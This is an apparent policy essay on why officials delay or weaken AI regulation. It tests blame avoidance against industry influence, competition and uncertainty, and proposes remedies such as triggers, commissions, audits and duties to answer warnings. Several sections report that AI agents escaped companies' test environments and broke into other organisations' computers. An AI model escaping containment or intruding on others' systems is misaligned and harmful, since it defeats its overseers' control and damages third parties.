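In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield (2025), Hochul said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This was a fair criticism of the ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk. There is no agreed test for such a risk, so a company could not have known in advance whether a release was legal. But she could have asked for a clearer ban instead of dropping it.

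Copying another state's law also makes a governor harder to attack. Hochul could tell companies that they already had to follow similar rules in California, and tell worried voters that she had matched the strictest state. The law was also set to take effect after the November 2026 election, in which she was seeking another term, so she avoided any dispute over enforcement before the vote.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul could have avoided more trouble by vetoing the RAISE Act. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that President Donald Trump had issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before she signed the bill. The order relied on federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It gave Hochul a ready excuse not to act. Industry influence therefore explains the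 weakening of the act better than fear of blame does, but neither explains very well why she signed it.

Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, accepted the result because it laid a foundation for "greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action in years to come". So supporters of strict rules may also prefer to start with disclosure if that is what they can get.

### Audits in Illinois

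Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's guide, describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The state House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

The audits are annual, and auditors must meet rules on competence and conflicts of interest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report concerns and send them monthly updates on their reports. New York's law has no protection for whistleblowers.

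Most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits do not start until January 2028, eighteen months after Pritzker signed the law. This fits the prediction that the most demanding duties will start late. The delay could also be innocent, because few firms have audited an AI laboratory and they need time to learn how. Yet in December 2026 a White House task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hiring an auditor is much quicker than completing an audit, but the deadline suggests that Illinois could have started sooner.

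The vote looks like the bandwagon Weaver described. Fear of blame probably helped the bill pass, though legislators may also have voted for it because they thought it was right.

Comparing Illinois with California gives some support to the explanations based on industry. California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the stricter bill. Illinois has far fewer AI jobs and much less tax revenue at stake, and it passed the strictest of the three state laws. But its legislators also acted later, when the dangers were more widely known. Three states are too few to separate the effect of industry from that of timing.

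### Attempts to override the states

Members of Congress have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In June 2025, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate's commerce committee had rewritten a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws so that states would have to comply to receive federal broadband funds. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium the following month.

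The Trump administration continued the campaign with the executive order of December 2025. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026).

In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The following month the two legislators introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI.

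Belief in innovation, competition with China or industry money explains the attempts to override state AI laws much better than fear of blame does. Companies had a clear interest in facing one set of rules instead of fifty. A member of Congress who wanted to avoid responsibility for AI could leave the matter to the states and blame them for whatever went wrong. Anyone who blocks state laws without putting strong federal rules in their place becomes an obvious target for blame after a disaster.

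Fear of blame is, however, the best explanation for the 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium, and here it worked against the industry. Some senators had supported the moratorium while it was one clause in a huge budget bill, but abandoned it when they had to vote on it separately, because few wanted to be on record as voting to leave the public unprotected.

### The White House changes course

In 2023, governments responded to expert warnings before any disaster. Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that OpenAI itself called for licensing. Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The evidence about AI had not become more reassuring, so a change in officials' beliefs explains the cancellation better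 than fear of blame does.

US administration officials spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that the administration changed its mind in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities.

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May. According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), he pulled out at the last minute, when technology leaders had already gathered at the White House. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the decision to concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness, which fits the explanation based on international competition.

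On 2 June, President Trump signed a revised order telling agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that this part of the order must not be read as authority for mandatory licensing. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) note in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that the White House also said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models.

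A voluntary scheme appeals to officials who fear blame. If a model does harm, the government can say it had no power to stop the release, and if a release is late, it can say the company agreed to the review. But the administration had also argued against regulation for more than a year, and a voluntary scheme let it respond to Mythos without contradicting itself.

In September the administration announced a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. In October Trump formed a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest companies, according to *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026).

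The force began by commissioning a report on the risks and asking an official to set up incident reporting. Either fear of blame or a lack of information would lead a government to take these steps first. By December the force was setting deadlines for outside audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the administration's approach as, in effect, approval before release.

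The June order counts against the prediction that officials respond to incidents much more than to tests. The Mythos announcement described what a model could do, and no attack had yet forced the government to act. But the finding was far less ambiguous than most test results, because the model could find and exploit real flaws in software. A clear, widely reported warning also leaves officials no excuse for doing nothing. Fear of blame and an honest response to better evidence could therefore both explain the change of course, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

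### Congress after the incidents

By early September 2026, the public knew that AI agents had escaped from companies' test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) complained that legislators were focused on other matters. The Senate was in recess until 14 September.

The mood in Congress changed within days of its return. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. Trahan and her fellow Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan group that urged House leaders to act immediately. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

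Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. This resembles agenda limitation, because members can claim credit for supporting a bill in committee, and nobody has to go on record against it if it never comes to a floor vote. However, House leaders had other reasons to hold the bills back, including a crowded calendar before an election and a president of their own party who disliked regulation, so it is unclear whether blame avoidance explains the delay.

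By December, three serious proposals were under consideration. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Led by** | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who evaluates models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
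| **Main constraint** | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, which no earlier bill had done. It is the only one with a Republican backer. None of the three would override stricter state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

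All three bills delegate the hard decisions to a regulator. Congress did the same with asbestos when it gave the job of clearing it from schools to a department that never received money for the work. These bills at least include the power to block a model. A better test of Congress's sincerity would be whether it pays for enough evaluators.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The delay is more likely meant to allow time to hire staff and write standards than to postpone trouble until after the next election. If Congress passed the act in early 2027, the main duties would begin in mid-2028, before that year's presidential election, and sponsors who wanted to avoid trouble before the vote would have chosen a longer delay.

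Officials mostly cite innovation when explaining their approach to AI. Obernolte said that rules must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Officials cannot be expected to admit that they are avoiding blame, so such statements do not rule it out. The statements are better evidence of an official's reasons if the official keeps making them after they become unpopular.

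### Europe and Britain

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, more than a year before California passed SB 53. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing, were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

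The European Commission justified the postponement by saying that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. It also presented the amendment as part of a drive to make European business more competitive. Both reasons are plausible, and commissioners do not face voters directly, so fear of losing votes is an unlikely cause. Industry pressure and economic competition are more likely.

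The same amendment banned AI tools that create fake nude images of people, starting in December 2026. Legislators delayed rules on harms that are mostly hard to trace but quickly banned one with identifiable victims. We would expect this contrast if they feared blame, but a ban on a single kind of product is also far easier to write and enforce than standards for hiring software.

In December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escaped agents, possibly within the month. Investigating after a visible incident is consistent with blame avoidance. However, the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only in August, so it could hardly have investigated much earlier.

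In Britain, Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying it to align with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

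Britain's delay in introducing an AI bill fits its foreign and economic policy at least as well as it fits fear of blame. A bigger bill that takes longer is a convenient way to postpone a promise without breaking it, but Britain also wanted American investment and had good reason to fear a quarrel with Washington. The government kept funding its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and officials should do this if they are genuinely uncertain.

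### Public opinion and campaign money

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to the title of an AP-NORC poll from October 2026. Pew had already found in 2023 that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but the issue mattered more to voters in 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll after the November midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily with them. Some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or noise from data centres rather than dangerous models.

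In articles for Transformer in December, the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran told his party to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wanted to win in 2028, and Trahan told Democrats not to wait that long.

The AI industry tried to give politicians a reason to hold back from acting on AI risk. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in 2025 with more than 100 million dollars from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. But Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign funds.

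Campaign money and fear of blame are hard to separate, because much of the money pays for advertisements that blame candidates. A super PAC might spend a million dollars attacking a legislator who sponsors a strict AI bill, but it has no reason to spend against one who does nothing. The threat can deter legislators even if the group never runs an advertisement.

Bills became stronger during the same months that the threat of industry money faded, the incidents became public, and the election approached. The timing fits all three explanations equally well, so it doesn't show whether industry money had been the main obstacle.

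### Why popular demand has not produced stricter law

If voters want regulation, fear of blame should push officials towards it. It probably has in some cases, such as the Senate's vote on the moratorium and the lopsided votes in Illinois. But popular support has had less influence on officials than the polls suggest.

Until 2026, few people based their vote on AI. The research on disaster prevention found that voters can strongly favour a policy and still not reward the politicians who adopt it. An official could safely ignore a majority that worried about AI but voted on prices or immigration.

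Polls also measure support for doing something about AI, and a modest law can satisfy that demand. Newsom and Hochul can both truthfully say they signed one of the country's first laws on frontier AI. Few voters will learn that New York's original bill banned some releases and the final one did not, but AI companies know the details. Officials therefore have reason both to pass a law and to keep it mild. This may be the most important way fear of blame has shaped AI policy, although it explains weak laws better than delay.

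Responsibility for AI is also widely shared. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assigned the most responsibility to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. In the United States, government responsibility is divided among fifty states, two houses of Congress and a president who opposes regulation, so a member of the House who does nothing can blame any of the others.

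Of the other explanations, lack of expertise seems the weakest for recent years, because California's experts reported in nine months and members of Congress have written detailed bills. Competition with China can help explain why federal officials resisted limits that states accepted, but not why governors weakened bills in their own states. Real uncertainty explains the early preference for disclosure well, but it explains much less of the response after AI companies' systems had broken into other people's computers.

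The next Congress should provide a clearer test of whether members are trying to avoid blame. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44, so from January 2027 they can bring any AI bill to a vote in the House. Senate rules let a minority block most bills, and overriding a presidential veto takes about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Members who mainly want a working law will therefore have to compromise with Republicans, while those who mainly want to avoid blame could pass a strict bill in the House and let Republican senators or the president take the blame for blocking it.

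## Rules and institutions that change who is blamed

Politicians will probably always fear blame, but rules can change which decisions they are blamed for. In the model in which voters may forgive a miss, the minister's evidence threshold is the chance that voters punish a false alarm, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance that they punish a miss. The table uses invented figures to show how different remedies would change this threshold.

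| Effect of the remedy | Voters punish a false alarm | Voters punish a miss | Minister's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Protects officials who act | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| Makes inaction harder to excuse | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Does both | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Protects officials whatever they do | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Leaves almost no blame for acting and no excuse for waiting | 1% | 100% | 1% |

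A remedy that does both leads to the right decision about the dam above the small town, where the benchmark is 10 per cent. The last remedy produces overreaction, because the minister would reinforce a dam with only a 2 per cent chance of failing. Protecting officials whatever they do does not change the threshold, although other motives, such as concern for the town, then have more influence on the decision.

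### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is a rule that requires a costly action when a measurement reaches a chosen level. For example, while all the gauges are steady and nobody knows which farmers would lose their water, the legislature could require the minister to lower any reservoir whose readings drift by more than 3 millimetres. If readings later drifted that far, the minister could blame the law for the farmers' losses, and a minister who overrode it would have no excuse if the dam collapsed.

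Several European countries have passed laws that automatically cut pensions, raise contributions or raise the retirement age as people live longer and pension finances worsen. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, calls this approach government by autopilot. Politicians want an unpopular change to happen, but long enough after the vote that nobody holds them responsible.

Politicians who can set an automatic trigger can also switch it off. Swedish and German politicians softened automatic pension cuts before elections but did not cancel them entirely. A weakened trigger may still achieve more than a promise to decide later.

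American politicians tried a harsher version with the federal budget, scheduling automatic cuts so unpleasant that both parties were supposed to agree on something better. They backed away when the cuts came due on 1 January 2013. Weaver considers this probably the most harmful of the seven strategies he discusses, because businesses reduced production and investment while they waited for the outcome.

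Pension triggers depend on figures that are hard to dispute, but a drifting gauge may be faulty, and farmers about to lose their water would be quick to say so. A trigger for an uncertain danger is therefore easier to defend if the measure it sets off is cheap and temporary, such as lowering the water while engineers drill. A trigger can also cause overreaction. Even if engineers later learned that a drift of 3 millimetres was harmless, a minister might hesitate to relax the rule for fear of being blamed for the next collapse.

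### Base closures and the deficit commission

An official can also act with less risk of blame if an independent body makes the painful choice. The best-known success is the closure of American military bases, which *Running for Cover* (Brito 2010) traces from the 1960s. The Defense Department announced 954 closures and other changes to bases between 1960 and 1969, and completed all but two. Members of Congress objected to losing bases in their districts, and by 1977 they had passed a law that gave them early notice of each proposal and required environmental studies, which opponents could challenge in court. No major base closed for the next eleven years.

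In 1988 Congress let a commission of twelve outside experts choose which military bases to close. The defense secretary had to accept the commission's whole list or none of it. If he accepted it, the closures would go ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting them all. The commission recommended closing or sharply cutting back 11 major bases and 80 smaller ones. A resolution to stop the plan failed by 381 votes to 43.

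No member of Congress ever had to vote to close a particular base, and members who lost one could still fight for it in public. Senator Phil Gramm joked beforehand that he could lie down in front of the bulldozers until an aide dragged him away, and Texans would say "it was like the Alamo". Senator Arlen Specter voted to create a later commission, then argued before the Supreme Court against its decision to close a shipyard in Philadelphia. He earned praise at home even though he lost the case.

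The protection weakened as people learned how the process worked. The first commission had less than three months, which left little time for lobbying. In 1993 a later commission took nine bases off the Pentagon's list, eight of which were represented on one of two Senate defence committees. Congress can also decline to authorise a commission. The authority last expired in April 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*. *Authorizing Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC)* (Cancian, 2016) reported that the administration had asked for a new round five years in a row and that both chambers had refused, although the Pentagon estimated that 22 per cent of its base capacity was surplus.

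The sponsors of a deficit commission wanted a law that would guarantee its plan a vote in Congress. Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00005* records that in 2010 the Senate supported the proposal by 53 to 46, short of the three-fifths it needed. President Barack Obama then created a commission by executive order. According to the Social Security Administration's *President Obama's Fiscal Commission Report*, this commission could not force Congress to consider anything, and 14 of its 18 members had to agree before it could even issue a formal report.

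The deficit plan, which would have cut 4 trillion dollars from the budget, won 11 votes. KUNC's *Deficit plan vote falls short of desired support* (2010) reported that five of the six senators on the panel supported it and five of the six House members opposed it. House members face voters every two years and senators every six, so the split is consistent with legislators fearing voters. However, twelve legislators are too few to rule out other reasons.

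The two commissions differed in who had to take responsibility. Sitting legislators made up two-thirds of the deficit commission, so the people who wanted to avoid blame had to sign the plan themselves. Even the version the Senate rejected would have required Congress to vote for the cuts, whereas bases closed unless Congress voted to save them. There was also wide agreement by 1988 that the country had too many bases, while the parties disagreed about whether to raise taxes or cut benefits. Weaver expects commissions to work best where such disagreements are modest and politicians mainly need "a collective fig leaf".

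Everyone knew the surplus bases existed, so their closure is only indirect evidence of how a commission would handle an uncertain warning. A dam commission would also have reasons to fear blame. If the public blamed it for every collapse but never for wasted water, it would reinforce too many dams. If it recommended nothing, the minister would have a new excuse for waiting.

### A duty to answer warnings

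Officials find inaction harder to excuse if they have to answer warnings in public. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order them. The US Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135* requires the transportation secretary to tell the board within 90 days whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The secretary must give a timetable for whatever the department adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses, and the board publishes the recommendation and the reply. The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

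This system makes delay visible but does not prevent it. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, examined 1,396 recommendations the board had made since 2000 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the department. Nearly a quarter were closed after action the board considered unacceptable, or were replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. Of the 187 still open, about a third had received an unacceptable response.

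In 2016, after a fatal crash in Ohio, the board asked the FAA to require flight data recorders and monitoring on charter and similar flights. It has repeated the request five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The FAA may have had good reasons to refuse some requests. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the agency, points out that it must show that a major rule is worth its cost, which the board doesn't have to do for its recommendations. Outsiders can at least judge that argument, because the correspondence is published.

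Coroners in the Australian state of Victoria also make safety recommendations. Since November 2009, most recipients have had to reply in writing within three months, and the court publishes the replies. *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?* (Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 90 organisations about 164 recommendations. The organisations had carried out 37 per cent because of the coroner, rejected 27 per cent, and already taken the recommended action in the rest. They said the risk to their reputation was an important reason in 62 per cent of the cases where they acted because of the coroner, and the compulsory, published reply in 52 per cent.

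These answers suggest that publicity influences organisations, but they are not evidence that the duty increased compliance. A study published before the duty began found that organisations in Victoria fully or partly accepted 39 per cent of recommendations, though it could not classify another third. The law also exempts government ministers, though the duty might be most useful for exposing their inaction.

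In England and Wales, anyone who receives a coroner's warning about future deaths has 56 days to reply, but there is no penalty for failing to do so. Researchers found poor compliance before the chief coroner began to name recipients who had not replied in 2025. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* found that health service bodies had replied to 51 per cent of the warnings and government bodies to 29 per cent. *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* found that fewer than half of recipients had replied or had their replies published. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) notes that only 16 of the 713 warnings from 2024 still lacked a reply. Naming recipients may have helped, but the earlier studies covered particular kinds of death and may have missed unpublished replies.

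A prompt reply can also be worthless. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* summarises research by Baker and colleagues (2023) on 210 replies to coroners about deaths linked to mental health. Some were generic, some cited existing policies that would not have prevented the death, and some blamed other organisations. A minister could answer the engineers the same way and then cite the reply as proof of having taken the warning seriously. Voters might then forgive a collapse more readily than if the minister had never replied.

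The duty could also lead to overreaction if officials approved precautions just to avoid signing a refusal. The swine flu memorandum put President Ford under that kind of pressure. Allowing officials to refuse with reasons helps only if someone will later judge those reasons fairly.

### Reviews that judge what officials knew

A fair review assesses what the official knew at the time, the losses each choice would have caused, and whether better evidence was coming. If voters accepted its findings, a minister who acted on a 15 per cent risk to the small town would avoid blame even if the dam proved sound, as would one who waited at 5 per cent even if it collapsed. Such a review moves the minister's threshold for acting towards the benchmark whether it was too high or too low, so it also discourages overreaction.

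International rules make prevention the sole purpose of an air accident investigation and exclude apportioning blame, which gives pilots and engineers less reason to hide mistakes. Coroners' warnings in England and Wales similarly exist for "public safety and learning, not fault-finding", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report* (2022). But ministers who were protected from blame whatever they did would still wait for the same level of certainty before acting, and protecting them only after a disaster would give them less to fear from waiting. It therefore makes sense to protect the people who report a danger while holding ministers responsible for how they respond.

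Reviews often come too late to help the official. Neustadt and Fineberg published their fairly balanced study of the swine flu programme in 1978, the year after Sencer lost his post. Reviewers must also overcome their own outcome bias and publish their evidence so that voters can check the verdict.

### Making prevention visible

Publicity might earn officials some credit for prevention, as the federal programme Project Impact may have done in the 1990s. It can also show whether a precaution was needed. In Fishman and Klunover's example, if a floodgate blocks a flood completely, nobody may ever know that a flood was coming, but if a little water gets through harmlessly, everyone can see that the gate worked. After reinforcing the dam, the minister could get similar evidence by leaving gauges in the rock to see whether the rock keeps moving.

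Publicity encourages the minister to act when voters are suspicious, but can discourage action when they are trusting. Suppose the gauges cut the chance that voters never learn whether the work was needed from 90 to 50 per cent, and that voters always blame the minister for skipping work that was needed. If voters reject every precaution they cannot confirm was needed, the minister's threshold for acting falls from 91 to 67 per cent. If they normally give the minister the benefit of the doubt, it rises from 9 to 33 per cent, because the gauges might expose a false alarm. The engineers would also have to publish the odds beforehand to protect a minister whose precaution proves unnecessary.

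### Thresholds and audits for AI

Several AI laws already require large developers to publish the safety frameworks they follow. A framework can work as a trigger if it specifies a test result and what the company will do if a model reaches it. A company that can rewrite its own framework can remove the trigger, much as politicians softened the pension cuts. Legislators could make this harder by requiring a company to give notice and publish its reasons before relaxing a threshold.

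The main objection to thresholds is that nobody yet knows where to set them. If a threshold is too low, repeated false alarms may discredit it. If it is too high, a company or minister can excuse inaction by saying that the model never reached the official danger level. Governments could reduce both problems by tying uncertain thresholds to modest measures, such as a few weeks of extra testing, and by setting a date to reconsider the thresholds.

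Independent audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, could give officials some of the protection from blame that the base-closure commission gave Congress. A governor who delayed a popular AI model could cite the auditor's findings. But an auditor who depends on the developer for work may be too lenient, and one who fears blame for a disaster may refuse to rule out any risk. Auditors should therefore have to estimate how likely a serious failure is and explain the estimate, because they could say of almost any model that they cannot rule out a risk.

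Responsibility can also be unclear inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains a code under which developers of general-purpose AI assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking each serious risk. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. This makes it harder for managers to blame one another for a missed risk, but it does little to make government officials answerable.

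### Incident reports and replies to AI warnings

An incident report is a dated record that somebody knew about a danger. It puts pressure on officials mainly if people outside their department can see it. Publishing every detail of a cyberattack could help other attackers, but an agency could publish a summary and give the full report to a legislative committee.

Companies may report more if they will not be punished for what they disclose, which is why aviation uses no-blame investigations. But complete immunity would also protect careless developers. One compromise would be to bar courts from using the safety investigators' conclusions while letting victims sue on other evidence.

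The European Union has a formal channel for warning about AI risks before an incident. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* describes a group of 60 independent experts whose tasks include alerting the Commission's AI Office to serious risks. Under *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), the experts can send a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level. The Commission "may" then use its powers to investigate, but the article does not require it to act.

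The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's experts to approve an alert. This should filter out weak warnings, but officials might treat a vote that narrowly failed as a reason to relax. The experts need only agree that they have reason to suspect a risk, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe could meet that test even if all of them expected the model to be harmless.

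If the American transport rules applied, the public could read each alert and a reasoned reply within 90 days. AI models can improve noticeably in that time, so the 30-day limit for urgent cases would suit serious alerts better. Officials would sometimes have to keep details secret, but they could still publish the date of the alert, their decision and who made it.

Critics could fairly object that officials would report instead of acting, as some organisations did when they answered coroners. A stricter duty would require officials to name a measure and a deadline, or to state what evidence would change their minds. The experts who sent the warning would then grade the reply publicly, as the NTSB does. Even this would achieve little if the agency lacked the power to delay a model or the staff to test it.

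### Who should decide

Automatic triggers and independent bodies also take decisions away from officials voters can remove. Congress kept the power to reject the whole list of base closures, but a town that lost its base had little chance of reversing the decision. An AI regulator that could halt a model might similarly impose large losses on people who had never voted for it.

The choice of threshold depends partly on how much a society should give up to avoid a catastrophe, which is a political question, and partly on how likely the catastrophe is, which is a question for experts. A legislature could therefore set the probability at which the government must act, and an independent panel could judge whether the risk from a model had reached it. Legislators would have to defend the threshold and experts would have to defend their estimate, so each group would answer for the part it was best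 placed to judge.

For a dam, engineers could base the estimate on how similar dams had behaved. AI experts have no comparable record, so making their estimate binding would in practice also give them much of the political choice. Legislators could limit this by letting an alert start a short, automatic delay that elected officials could extend only by public vote. Some officials would then vote to let the delay end because they feared the industry, and others would vote to extend it because they feared the next disaster.
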